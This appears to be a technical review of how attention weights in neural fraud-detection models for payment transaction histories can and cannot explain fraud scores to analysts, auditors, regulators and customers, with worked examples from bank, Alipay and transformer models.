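# Attention-based explanations of fraud predictions from transaction histories: what they can and cannot show to analysts, auditors and regulators

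## How fraud models read transaction histories, and who needs their scores explained

Payment fraud detection means deciding, usually while the customer waits, whether a payment is genuine or fraudulent. Banks and payment firms used to do this with hand-written rules. Today they combine rules with statistical models, many of them neural networks trained on large numbers of past payments already marked as fraudulent or genuine. A neural network produces a score for each new payment but no reason for the score. The employee who has to decide whether to release the payment needs a reason, as do the colleagues who check the model, the authorities, and the customer.

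Many of these networks compute *attention weights*, numbers that set how heavily each part of a customer's recent history counts in the calculation. The weights look like reasons for the score, and researchers and firms often present them that way. Whether that is justified depends on how the network produces the score and on what each person wants to know.

### From payment to decision

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe how Ant International, a payments company where their model has been live since June 2026, processes a card payment. When the payment arrives, one service collects its details and fetches the past events of the user, the card and the device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model then computes a risk score in about 47 milliseconds on average. A separate service combines the score with the company's current rules and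 a limit on how many payments the company is willing to interfere with. The whole sequence has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

In most systems the score is a fraud probability between 0 and 1, and the firm acts when the score passes a threshold. The bank can let the payment through, refuse it, or ask the customer to prove who they are (Achituve, Kraus and Goldberger, 2019, *Interpretable Online Banking Fraud Detection Based on Hierarchical Attention Mechanism*). It can also send an alert to a human. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative card system at a European retail bank, where payments above the threshold are either blocked automatically or sent to an analyst's queue, depending on the amount and the model's confidence.

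A payment's fraud score is separate from the decision to block it. Two banks could run the same model on the same payment and both get a score of 0.6, yet only one would block it because their thresholds differ. A rule might also block a payment that the model scored as harmless, in which case even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the block.

### Why the history matters, and its order

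An *event* is one entry in a customer's history, such as a login, a payment or a change of address. Its *fields* are its recorded properties, such as amount, device, country and time. The *transaction history* is the time-ordered list of events that a fraud model reads to score the latest one.

Whether a payment looks suspicious depends on the customer's earlier transactions. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (Branco, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a $10,000 payment, which is unremarkable for a customer who often spends that much but suspicious for one who has only ever made small purchases. Timing also matters, since ten identical payments that would look like a habit over ten days look like an attack if they are made within ten seconds.

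Older models capture some of this through what Branco and colleagues call profiles, which are running totals such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours. But a total discards the order of events, which often matters for detecting fraud. In one fraud that Achituve and colleagues found in the records of a South American bank, the criminal first changed some of the customer's personal information and then made the final transaction, both times from a device the customer had not used before. Customers often change their details or buy new phones, so neither means much alone, and a change of details a month after a payment would reveal almost nothing about that payment.

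Han and colleagues give an example of a card fraud sequence with three payment attempts. The first attempt fails. The second comes from the same device and internet address but uses a different card, and it also fails. The fraudster then changes both card and device but keeps the same address, and the third attempt succeeds, 120 seconds after the first. Seen alone, the successful payment might look like a new customer's first purchase.

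In an offline test on a sample of Ant's payments, Han and colleagues removed the histories and left their model with the payment's own details and a map of links between users. The share of all risky payments that the model caught in its top 0.5% of scores fell from about 10% to under 2%. No other single input mattered as much. But in the company's samples, 31% of payments at one large online marketplace and 77% at a pooled group of other merchants had an empty history. Explanations of those payments' scores cannot point to past events.

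### Why false alarms dominate

Fraud is very rare. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) shows that 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made with European cards in 2024 were fraudulent. That is 0.015%, or about one in 6,500. For credit transfers, the share was 0.002%.

At such rates accuracy is a useless measure, because a model that never raised an alert would be right 99.985% of the time on cards. People who build fraud models instead look at *precision*, the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud, and *recall*, the share of fraud that the alerts catch. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) defines both in the usual way. Raising one measure tends to lower the other, and too many alerts will overwhelm the investigators.

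The South American bank gives a sense of the scale. Its analysts marked 22,500 of 26.1 million events as fraud over six months, and it worked with a threshold at which 4% of genuine events count as suspicious. Four per cent of 26 million is over a million. So even if the model had caught every single fraud, there would have been about 46 false alarms for each one, and a precision of around 2%. (Many of those alarms would presumably have led to an extra authentication step, with no analyst involved.)

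A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fraud. Ant International intervenes in only the top 0.5% of payments by score. In a live trial in the summer of 2026, that group included 29.79% of the risky payments, compared with 7.39% under the older tree-based model, so about 70% were still missed. If those figures held at the European card fraud rate, a million payments would contain about 154 frauds, and the 5,000 interventions would catch 46 of them. More than 99% of the interventions would affect genuine customers. Ant's own fraud rate is probably different, so this calculation gives only an order of magnitude.

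One can imagine much better numbers, such as the 71% precision and 83% recall of Mestre and colleagues' representative system, where fraud is 0.08% of payments. To match them, a model could wrongly flag only about one genuine payment in 3,700, about 150 times fewer than the South American bank's threshold allows. It seems safer to assume that most alerts are false. An explanation therefore has to do more than make an alert look justified, because the right response is usually to dismiss it.

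### What an attention weight is

Branco and colleagues' network squeezes the whole past of a card into one fixed-size summary and updates it after each payment. This is fast, but once the events are inside the summary nobody can simply read off how much each one counted. Attention keeps the events apart for longer. The network gives each event $t$ in a history of $m$ events a relevance number $r_t$, which can be any positive or negative number, and converts these into weights with a formula called the softmax:

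$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r_j}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. The model then averages over the events, weighting each by its $\alpha_t$. The same formula works on the fields within one event.

Suppose a history has three events, a login, a change of details and a payment, with relevance numbers 1, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to 30.19. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.09 for the login, 0.67 for the change of details and 0.24 for the payment. An analyst's screen would highlight the change of details, which would seem plausible to anyone who has worked on account takeovers.

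Adding 10 to all three relevance numbers would not change the weights. An event's weight is only relative to the other events in the same history, so even a history with no fraud has a top-weighted event. If a history has only one event, that event gets a weight of 1, whatever it is.

Attention weights are a *built-in explanation*, one read from quantities the model already computes to make its prediction. Achituve and colleagues, at Bar-Ilan University, built their bank model on attention alone and offered its weights as the explanation of its decisions. The alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the prediction. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes one such procedure. The procedure replaces chosen events or fields with average values, records how the score changes, and uses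 many such trials to calculate an *attribution*, a list of numbers that divides the score among the inputs. A post-hoc method also works when the firm can only send a model inputs and get scores back, as may happen with a vendor's product, whereas reading attention weights requires access to the model's internal values.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, distinguishes *local* explanations, which identify the inputs behind one particular output, from *global* ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. Attention weights are local, and although averaging them over thousands of alerts could give a rough global picture, that average would need its own justification.

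### Faithful and plausible

Imagine a bank blocks a payment by a 74-year-old customer. The analyst's screen highlights three events: a new device enrolment, a login from that device, and a large transfer. This pattern is typical of an account takeover, so the analyst accepts the explanation at once. But suppose the same three events would have scored well below the threshold for a 35-year-old customer. Then the older customer's age pushed the score over the threshold, and the analyst could not see this from the screen.

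That explanation was plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. The imagined case resembles a real one. When Bento and colleagues examined a model for detecting account takeovers, fraud analysts recognised the familiar sequence of enrolment, login and transaction in the attributions. The attributions also gave surprisingly high importance to the client's age, and a later audit confirmed that the model raised more false alarms for older clients. If the method had shown only the familiar sequence, the analysts would have had no reason to object.

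Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot establish whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning by judging whether it looks right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without matching the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

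Jacovi and Goldberg argue that built-in explanations should face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc ones. They cite attention, which people assumed was faithful until later work cast doubt on it. They also think faithfulness comes in degrees, and that demanding perfection would rule out every method. Six years later, validating faithfulness is still an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

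### Four readers, four questions

A fraud analyst has to decide whether a payment is fraudulent, which is a question about the customer and the payment and only indirectly about the model. An explanation helps if it sends the analyst to the events worth checking, and in principle even an unfaithful one could do that. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes that finance staff typically don't need the full mechanics of a model and want explanations they can use in a file note or in an answer to a regulator. But a file note such as "the system flagged the change of address" is a statement about the model, and an unfaithful explanation can make it false.

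Model validators, who check a bank's model independently of its developers, and auditors both ask whether the model works as its documentation describes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, includes two checks under validation in its guidance: whether the model is conceptually sound, and how its outputs compare with what actually happened. Both checks concern the model as a whole. A validator who looked only at individual alerts might never discover the problem with older clients, because it is a difference in error rates across thousands of people.

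Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, want to know whether the bank has the risk under control and understands its model well enough to notice when it fails. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect this to be a matter of degree, and they would accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards.

Customers want to know why the bank blocked their payment. For them, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, such as a smaller amount or a shop in the customer's home country. This format is appealing, but it would be just as useful to a fraudster. How much a bank must or may disclose is partly a question of law.

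No single kind of explanation seems likely to serve all four. Mestre and colleagues scored five post-hoc methods for compliance staff, for users such as analysts and customer service agents, and for developers, and a different method scored highest for each group. They based the scores on their own ratings and did not test the methods with real users, so the scores carry limited weight, but it is plausible that the groups' needs conflict.

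One great practical advantage of attention weights is that the model has already computed them when it produces the score, so showing them uses almost none of a 250-millisecond time limit. A bank could easily show the same highlighted events to the analyst, the validator, the supervisor and the customer. Which of their four questions would the weights help to answer?

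## How hierarchical attention produces a score and an explanation together

In the model that Achituve and colleagues built for the South American bank, the fraud score is a weighted average of separate scores for each event. Anyone who can read the network's internal values can therefore work out exactly how much each event contributed to the score. The attention weights alone are not enough for this. The calculation also doesn't work for the fields, or for several other fraud models that use attention.

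### From fields to events

The model uses 57 fields per event, each with a fixed set of possible values. Most of the bank's records already had this form, such as browser type and operating system. Achituve and colleagues divided payment amounts into ranges by hand, replaced internet addresses with locations, and split each timestamp into minute, hour, day of the week and week of the month.

The network first looks up an *embedding* for each value, which is a list of 32 numbers learned during training. Write $e_{ti}$ for the embedding of field $i$ in event $t$. A small neural network $g$ and a learned vector $w$ convert each embedding into a relevance number, and the softmax turns the 57 relevance numbers into field weights $\beta_{ti}$. The weighted average of the embeddings, $x_t$, then represents the whole event:

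$$\beta_{ti} = \frac{\exp(w^\top g(e_{ti}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{57} \exp(w^\top g(e_{tj}))}, \qquad x_t = \sum_{i=1}^{57} \beta_{ti}\, e_{ti}$$

Averaging keeps $x_t$ at 32 numbers, whereas placing the embeddings side by side would take 1,824.

A field's relevance number depends only on that field's own value. A browser gets the same relevance number in a $5 payment as in a $5,000 payment, and its weight differs only because the other fields change the total it is divided by. If the browser matters only when the payment is large, the later layers of the network can learn this, but the field weights will not show it.

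### From events to a score

A six-layer network $h$ reads $x_t$ and produces an event score $p_t$, with a final function $\sigma$ that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network also computes a relevance number $r_t$ for the event from the fourth of those six layers, so the event's score and its weight share much of their calculation. The softmax turns the relevance numbers into event weights $\alpha_t$, and the model averages:

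$$p_t = \sigma(h(x_t)), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha_t\, p_t$$

Achituve and colleagues describe this as a two-step process. The model picks one event at random, choosing event $t$ with probability $\alpha_t$, and then uses that event alone to classify the whole history, labeling it fraud with probability $p_t$. The score is the overall probability that the history is labeled fraud. Event $t$'s *contribution* is $\alpha_t p_t$, the probability that the model picks that event and then labels the history fraud. The contributions add up to the score.

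Suppose a history has three events, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The history's score is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.41. The last column below shows each event's pull on that average, which is its weight multiplied by the difference between its score and 0.41.

| Event | Weight | Event score | Contribution | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
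| Login | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.186 |
| Change of details | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | +0.147 |
| Payment | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | +0.039 |

The login has by far the largest weight but the smallest contribution. The change of details supplies about two thirds of the score. If the bank's screen highlighted events by weight, it would direct the analyst to the login, which is the main reason the score isn't higher. Without the login, the other two events would average 0.875.

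Contributions alone don't show whether an event counted for or against fraud. Event scores are never negative, so every event, even the login, appears to add something. To tell, an analyst also needs the event score or the pull.

Researchers in other fields have arrived at the same product. For tissue images, *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) derives each region's contribution from both its attention and its own prediction, and warns that attention alone is not equivalent to that contribution. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, multiply attention by a separate prediction for each time point. They tested explanations on 85 datasets by removing time points in order of importance, and attention weights alone explained the predictions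 poorly. They had expected this, because a weight doesn't indicate which class a time point supports. The same is true in fraud detection, where the weight on the login doesn't show whether the login looked fraudulent or genuine.

*SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) kept the product but changed how the network aggregates it. On artificial web-traffic data with patterns planted at known positions, its explanations scored 0.765 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.681 for the earlier model. This is decent evidence that such products can be used to find the right part of a series, although the planted patterns were not disguised as ordinary behaviour.

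An event's own score is worth showing separately from its contribution. In Achituve and colleagues' design, $p_t$ is the score the model would give if event $t$ were the entire history. A payment with an event score of 0.95 and a weight of 0.01 contributes less than 0.01, but an analyst would probably still want to look at it. In *TRACK*, Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in a model for detecting money laundering. The model calculates how suspicious each transaction is alone, which they use to rank transactions for review, and separately calculates the transaction's exact share of the account's score.

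Their ranking works fairly well, even though they trained the model only on labels for whole accounts. On a real interbank network, the top-ranked transaction was a flagged one in 84% of the flagged cases, compared with 46% for a random order. (Half of all cases there had two transactions or fewer, so chance does well.)

### Why field weights do not add up

The fields enter the event vector as a weighted average, but six layers of nonlinear calculation separate that vector from the event score. A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with 2 for a new device or an unfamiliar country and 0 for anything familiar, and both fields have a weight of 0.5. Either one alone gives an average of 1, and both together give 2. Suppose also that the network has learned to output 0.05 when the average is 1 and 0.9 when it is 2.

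The score of 0.9 comes from the combination of device and country, since each alone produced only 0.05. Nothing inside the network divides the score between the two fields, so any division, including the even split that the weights suggest, needs a rule from outside. The weights are also 0.5 and 0.5 in all three situations, so they can't distinguish the alarming event from the harmless ones.

In the real model, a field also affects the prediction through the event weights. It changes the event vector, which changes both the event's score and its weight, and the softmax then changes the weights of all the other events. Multiplying a field weight by an event's contribution would therefore produce a number that doesn't correspond to anything the network computed.

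Achituve and colleagues' results show how a field weight can mislead. They took the event with the highest weight in each history and averaged the field weights for each operating system and browser. Values that appeared only in genuine histories tended to get higher weights than values that appeared in both genuine and fraudulent ones. So a high weight on a browser may be a reason to release the payment.

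### What a weighted average cannot represent

The exact accounting for events has a drawback, because a history's score is an average of its event scores and can never exceed the highest one. A history can score 0.9 only if at least one event scores 0.9 or more on its own. In many account takeovers, however, the sequence looks alarming even though no single event does.

The network computes each event's score and relevance number from that event's fields alone and combines events only in the final average, so it never compares amounts or devices across events. It can react to a device the customer hasn't used before only if one of the 57 fields already records that the device is new, or if the device type itself is suspicious. The order of events matters only through the time fields, so shuffling the list without changing those fields would leave the score unchanged. This is a serious restriction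 for a model meant to read sequences, and better explanations would not remove it.

*An Explainable Attention Network for Fraud Detection in Claims Management*, by Farbmacher, Löw and Spindler, simulates health-insurance fraud using 100,000 artificial claims with up to 100 items each. A claim is labelled suspicious if it contains two particular items together. For a claim with only those two items, a weighted average of item scores would have to lie between the two scores, so it could not flag the pair and also clear each item alone.

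Farbmacher and colleagues avoided this by multiplying each item vector by a weight between 0 and 1, adding up the results, and passing the sum through further nonlinear layers. Their weights don't have to sum to one, so a longer claim can produce a larger total. The model separated the suspicious claims perfectly, and its attention weights picked out exactly the two planted items every time. So weights can identify the right items even when they don't decompose the score. With three such rules instead of one, the weights marked an average of 2.88 items per claim, out of about 50. The extra items belonged to one of the rules but appeared without their partner, and the model marked them because it encoded each item separately. A version that first mixed the items through self-attention predicted just as well, but its weights did not identify the planted items.

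This is encouraging for networks that encode events separately, such as Achituve and colleagues' bank model. But that model's weights must sum to one, so it cannot give two events full weight at once. The simulation also contained no noise, and Farbmacher and colleagues treated it as an easy test that a model would have to pass before anyone trusted its weights on real claims.

### How well the bank model detected fraud

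The bank's records came from six months of 2017. For each event to be scored, Achituve and colleagues collected the customer's events from the preceding seven days, which gave histories of 28 events on average. They trained on histories ending in the first four months, used the fifth month to choose between versions of the model, and tested on the sixth. This split reasonably reflects real use, where a bank applies a model to fraud committed after training.

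They compared models by their performance while at most 4% of genuine histories raise a false alarm, the bank's own limit at the time. Their measure is the standardised area under the top part of the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Users' Behavior Sequences with Hierarchical Explainable Network for Cross-domain Fraud Detection*, spell out the usual formula. If $A$ is the raw area up to a maximum false alarm rate $f$, then

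$$\text{standardised area} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - f^2/2}{f - f^2/2}\right)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Inverting this formula gives the average recall over false alarm rates from 0 to 4%, which is easier to interpret.

| Treatment of the history | Standardised area | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over fields and events | 0.767 | 54% |
| Attention over events only | 0.759 | 53% |
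| LSTM | 0.756 | 52% |
| Latest event only | 0.715 | 44% |
| Fixed weights that favour recent events | 0.714 | 44% |
| Plain average of event scores | 0.661 | 34% |

(The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network that reads events in order and updates a running summary.)

The full model's lead over the LSTM is small, and Achituve and colleagues report one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. Measured by money saved, the LSTM was slightly ahead at the three strictest thresholds, and the attention model was equal or better at the rest. At the 4% threshold, the attention model would have prevented almost 80% of the monetary loss. It is safer to conclude that attention roughly matched the LSTM here, which is still a good result for a model whose score can be broken into parts.

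Event attention matters to the predictions. Replacing it with a plain average cut average recall from 54% to 34%, worse than ignoring the past altogether, presumably because averaging dilutes the signal from one fraudulent event among 27 ordinary ones. Lim and colleagues found a similar gap on the interbank network, where average precision (precision summarized over all levels of recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.443 with a plain average and 0.661 with attention. At the South American bank, field attention added only about one percentage point of average recall over event attention alone. Because the field weights add little accuracy, their main value would have to be as an explanation, although they are also weakest in that role.

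The score is not the real probability of fraud, because Achituve and colleagues used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine histories in each round of training, although only about one event in 1,160 was fraudulent. If the model were well calibrated on the balanced data, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a real probability of about 0.8% at the bank. A contribution of 0.27 is therefore only a share of the score.

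### The four explained cases

Achituve and colleagues illustrate the explanations with four histories of ten events each. They don't say how they chose these histories. For each one, they list the highest-weighted events and the highest-weighted fields within those events.

In one correctly detected fraud, the fraudster made a quick series of payment attempts for slightly different amounts, mostly to the same beneficiary. Events 6, 8 and 9 had the highest weights, and the fields with the highest weights were the time, transaction type, amount and beneficiary. The other detected fraud was the account takeover, in which event 8, the change of personal details, had the highest weight.

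Both explanations are plausible, and an analyst could use them. But the one about repeated payments depends on comparing events with one another, which the network does not do. Its weights show which events and fields it emphasised. A person who looked at the whole history noticed that the amounts differed slightly and that the beneficiary stayed the same.

The other two cases are errors. In the first, the model missed a fraud at event 10, the latest event and the only fraudulent one. It gave that event the highest weight, and location and device had the most weight among the event's fields, but both resembled the customer's earlier activity. Achituve and colleagues "speculate" that the model therefore treated the history as genuine. In the second case, a false alarm, the bank's policies had stopped the customer from completing events 7 to 9, and the researchers again "speculate" that the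 model treated this as a suspicious pattern.

Achituve and colleagues did not need to guess which events the model rated as suspicious, because it had already computed a score for each one, but their published table gives only the weights. In the missed fraud, a low score for event 10 would have confirmed that the network rated the payment as ordinary. A high score would have meant that the other events had diluted its effect, a different fault that needs a different remedy. In the false alarm, high scores for events 7 to 9 would have shown that those events drove the alert, but not that they did so because they were refused. Achituve and colleagues also did not run a deletion test, which would have involved removing the highlighted events and measuring the change in the overall score.

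In genuine histories the highest attention weight usually fell on the latest event, while in fraudulent ones it was spread more evenly over the past. Achituve and colleagues take this to mean that earlier events triggered the detection. They may well be right, but a high weight on an early event could also mean that the event lowered the score, as the login did in the worked example.

### Hierarchical attention without event scores

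Zhu and colleagues also use attention over fields and events. Their Hierarchical Explainable Network, first presented in 2020, detects payments with stolen cards at an international e-commerce company. It outperformed four other models in each of the four countries they tested. Its weights would look the same on a screen as the bank model's, but the network uses them differently in its calculation.

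An event's vector in this network is a weighted sum of its field embeddings plus an unweighted sum of the products of every pair of embeddings. With 56 fields there are 1,540 pairs, so a field with a weight close to zero still contributes to the event vector through 55 products.

The event weights then average the vectors of past events into one history vector $s$. No event gets a fraud score of its own. The network joins $s$ to the vector $e_T$ of the current payment and passes both through several nonlinear layers, written as MLP:

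$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(\text{MLP}([s, e_T]) + \sum_{i=1}^{56} c_i + c_0\Big)$$

The event weights don't split the score into contributions from each event, because there is nothing to multiply each weight by to get a contribution. The current payment has no event weight, and the weights on past events sum to one even when those events had no effect on the payment's score. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) makes the related point that regions of a tissue image with low attention can still contribute substantially when the model has nonlinear layers.

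One part of the formula is a sum of learned numbers $c_i$, one for the value of each field in the current payment. Zhu and colleagues show that these numbers work much like a blacklist and a whitelist. A group of cards with 77 frauds in 78 payments was among the values rated riskiest, and a group with none in 5,972 was among the safest. Because $\sigma$ is applied after the sum, the same addition changes the scores of different payments by different amounts. Adding 1 raises a score of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises a score of 0.01 only to about 0.03. The nonlinear layers also take the current payment as input and can cancel what the $c_i$ add.

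A further problem is that one score can come with two different explanations, as in Zhu and colleagues' main example. To adapt the model to a country with little data, they combine a part that learns from several countries with a part specific to the new one, and a third level of attention weights the two. The model gave a score of 0.97 to a fraudulent payment that followed a registration and four earlier payment attempts. The shared part had a weight of 0.56 and emphasised events 1, 2 and 4 and the card fields, which fits a fraudster who used a risky card and then changed its expiry date. The country-specific part had a weight of 0.44 and emphasised events 2 to 5 and the fields for the item and the result, which fits someone who tried to buy the same item four times and failed verification each time.

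Both accounts are believable and may be true of the fraudster. But an analyst still can't tell from them how much of the 0.97 score came from the changed expiry date. Multiplying the three levels of attention weights together wouldn't show this either, because nonlinear layers follow them.

### Attention over time gaps

Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Time Attention based Fraud Transaction Detection Framework*, use attention mainly to improve accuracy. Their model, which ran at Alipay, Ant Financial's payment platform, uses the time between events, which the bank model barely captures. A recurrent network reads the events in order and produces a state, a list of numbers, at each one. The model sorts each time gap into a category, looks up an embedding for it, and calculates the attention weight from the state and the gap together. Two events with similar states can therefore get different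 weights if one came seconds after the event before it and the other came hours after.

The attention weights apply to the recurrent states, which already include information from other events. The model uses one set of weights to average the states for up to 200 clicks from the past two days, and another set for up to 32 transactions from the past ten days. It then joins the two averages to a summary of the customer's profile, which has no attention weight, and feeds all three into another nonlinear network. A weight of 0.4 on a transaction means that its state makes up 40% of the transaction average. It doesn't measure how much the clicks or the profile mattered.

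Time attention improved detection. The 0.05% of payments that the best version scored highest included 86.4% of all fraud, compared with 83.0% for the same recurrent network with attention that ignored time. The test data contained only 135 frauds, so the difference is about five frauds. Li and colleagues don't offer the weights as reasons for individual alerts, so they didn't need to provide a decomposition.

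*SCAFDS* (2026), a design for detecting fraud between banks, also averages recurrent states with attention weights, but it presents the weights as a time-ordered evidence trail for suspicious activity reports, the confidential reports that banks file with the authorities when they suspect financial crime. It says the weights identify the past transactions that most strongly influenced the fraud determination. Its formulas contain no event scores, so they don't support that claim. A bank that named a particular transfer in such a report as the main cause of the alert would need evidence other than the weights.

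## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

How much an attention weight affects the score depends on what the weighted vector contains and on what the network does with the average afterwards. In recurrent networks and transformers, the vector usually mixes information from several events, and more layers of calculation follow. Since 2019, researchers in language processing have measured how much weight and influence differ in such networks. They worked with text, so applying their results to payments requires some care.

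### What the weight multiplies

The simplest case is one layer of attention with a linear output. Let $v_t$ be the vector for event $t$, and let $\theta$ be the learned coefficients that turn the averaged vector into a raw score $z$:

$$z = \theta^\top \sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha_t v_t = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta^\top v_t$$

Event $t$ adds $\alpha_t s_t$ to the raw score. The number $s_t$ depends on the vector's length and direction. It plays the same role as the event score in the South American bank's model, but it has no upper limit and can be negative, in which case the event lowers the raw score. If $s_t$ is zero, the event adds nothing, however large its weight.

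Different weights can also produce the same average. In the previous section's example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a login, a change of details and a payment gave a score of 0.41. Weights of 0.56, 0.02 and 0.42 give the same score, but then the payment supplies most of it and the change of details almost none. With three or more events and a single number as output, there are always infinitely many sets of weights that give the same result. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, points to proposed corrections for both problems. One accounts for the magnitude of the weighted vectors, and another removes the part of the attention pattern that cancels in the average.

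Recurrence, as in the Alipay model and SCAFDS, also mixes information from different events. The state at event $t$ summarises all events up to $t$, and in a two-way network it includes later events too. If a customer changes an address and then makes a payment, the bank's screen would show a weight of 0.8 on the payment's state as 0.8 on the payment, even if the address change caused the alarm.

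### Attention in many layers

A transformer has no running summary. Instead, each layer rebuilds every event's vector as a weighted average over the history. The weights come from

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are learned transformations of the event vectors, with $d_k$ numbers in each row. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights with which event $i$ draws on every event, and each row sums to one. Several *heads* do this in parallel with different transformations. A *skip connection* then adds the old vector to the new one, a small nonlinear network processes each position, and the next layer starts again.

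After a few layers, the vector in the login's position contains information from across the history. The login also has no single attention weight. A model with 3 layers and 4 heads has 12 weight tables, with 120,000 entries in total for a history of 100 events. Showing an analyst one weight per event requires choosing a layer or combining the layers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found that attention was a poor guide to which words affected a model's prediction, even in the layer closest to the output. They trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded the effect on the prediction, and compared the resulting ranking of words with their ranking by attention in each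 layer. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

Their remedy, *attention rollout*, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ into one table $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1$$

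Each entry of $R$ is the sum, over all paths from an output position to an input event, of the product of the weights along each path, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains.

For example, a two-layer model might process a change of details followed by a payment, with each event attending only to itself and earlier events. The payment's attention weights are 0.8 on the change of details and 0.2 on itself in the first layer, then 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. A screen based on the last layer would show 0.1 for the change of details, but the payment's own vector already contains a good deal of information about that change from the first layer. Rollout counts both the direct route and the route through the payment's vector, giving 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43.

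On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the placeholder test from 0.29 to 0.71. Its correlation with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, rose less, from 0.46 to 0.54. On a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, which is close to useless. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. It did about as well as rollout or somewhat better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the length of the history.

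Rollout accounts for the mixing between layers but not for most of the other problems. It ignores the length and direction of the vectors, so it has nothing that corresponds to the $s_t$ of the simple case. It leaves out the nonlinear networks, treats all heads as equally important, and assumes that the skip connection always carries exactly half of the information. It also produces the same map to explain why the payment looks fraudulent as to explain why it looks genuine. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses gradients to produce a separate map for each answer, and notes that Abnar and Zuidema did not test rollout against any standard of relevance independent of the network.

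Many transaction models are *decoders*, in which each event can attend only to itself and earlier events. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the earliest inputs in such models. For example, with two events and perfectly even attention, the later event keeps only 75% of its rollout weight in each layer, because 25% passes to the earlier event and can never return. After 12 layers the earlier event has 97% of the weight, whatever the events are. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before applying rollout to a decoder.

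### Transformers trained on payment histories

In *A Natural Language Processing Approach for Financial Fraud Detection* (2022), Fernández Rodríguez, Papale and colleagues presented what they believed was the first transformer for detecting fraud. Much larger models followed in 2025 and 2026. Developers first train these on huge numbers of unlabelled transactions, usually to predict the next transaction or fill in hidden details, and then adapt them to tasks such as fraud detection. *TREASURE* (2025) describes Visa's model, which predicts sixteen properties of a cardholder's next transaction. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes another model for consumer payments, trained on billions of transactions. *FraudTransformer* (2025), a research paper that HSBC cleared for publication, adapts the GPT design to fraud detection. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, summarises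 several of these projects, including PRAGMA, a family of models for consumer banking.

| Model | Size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022 | 2 million parameters | 1 million transactions at an Italian bank |
| *TREASURE*, 2025 | 3 layers with 4 heads each, in the published experiments | 6 billion card transactions |
| PRAGMA, 2026 | 10 million to 1 billion parameters | 24 billion events from 26 million users |
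| Antom (Han and colleagues), 2026 | 7 billion parameters, about 1.7 billion active per task | Mainly Ant International's own payment data |

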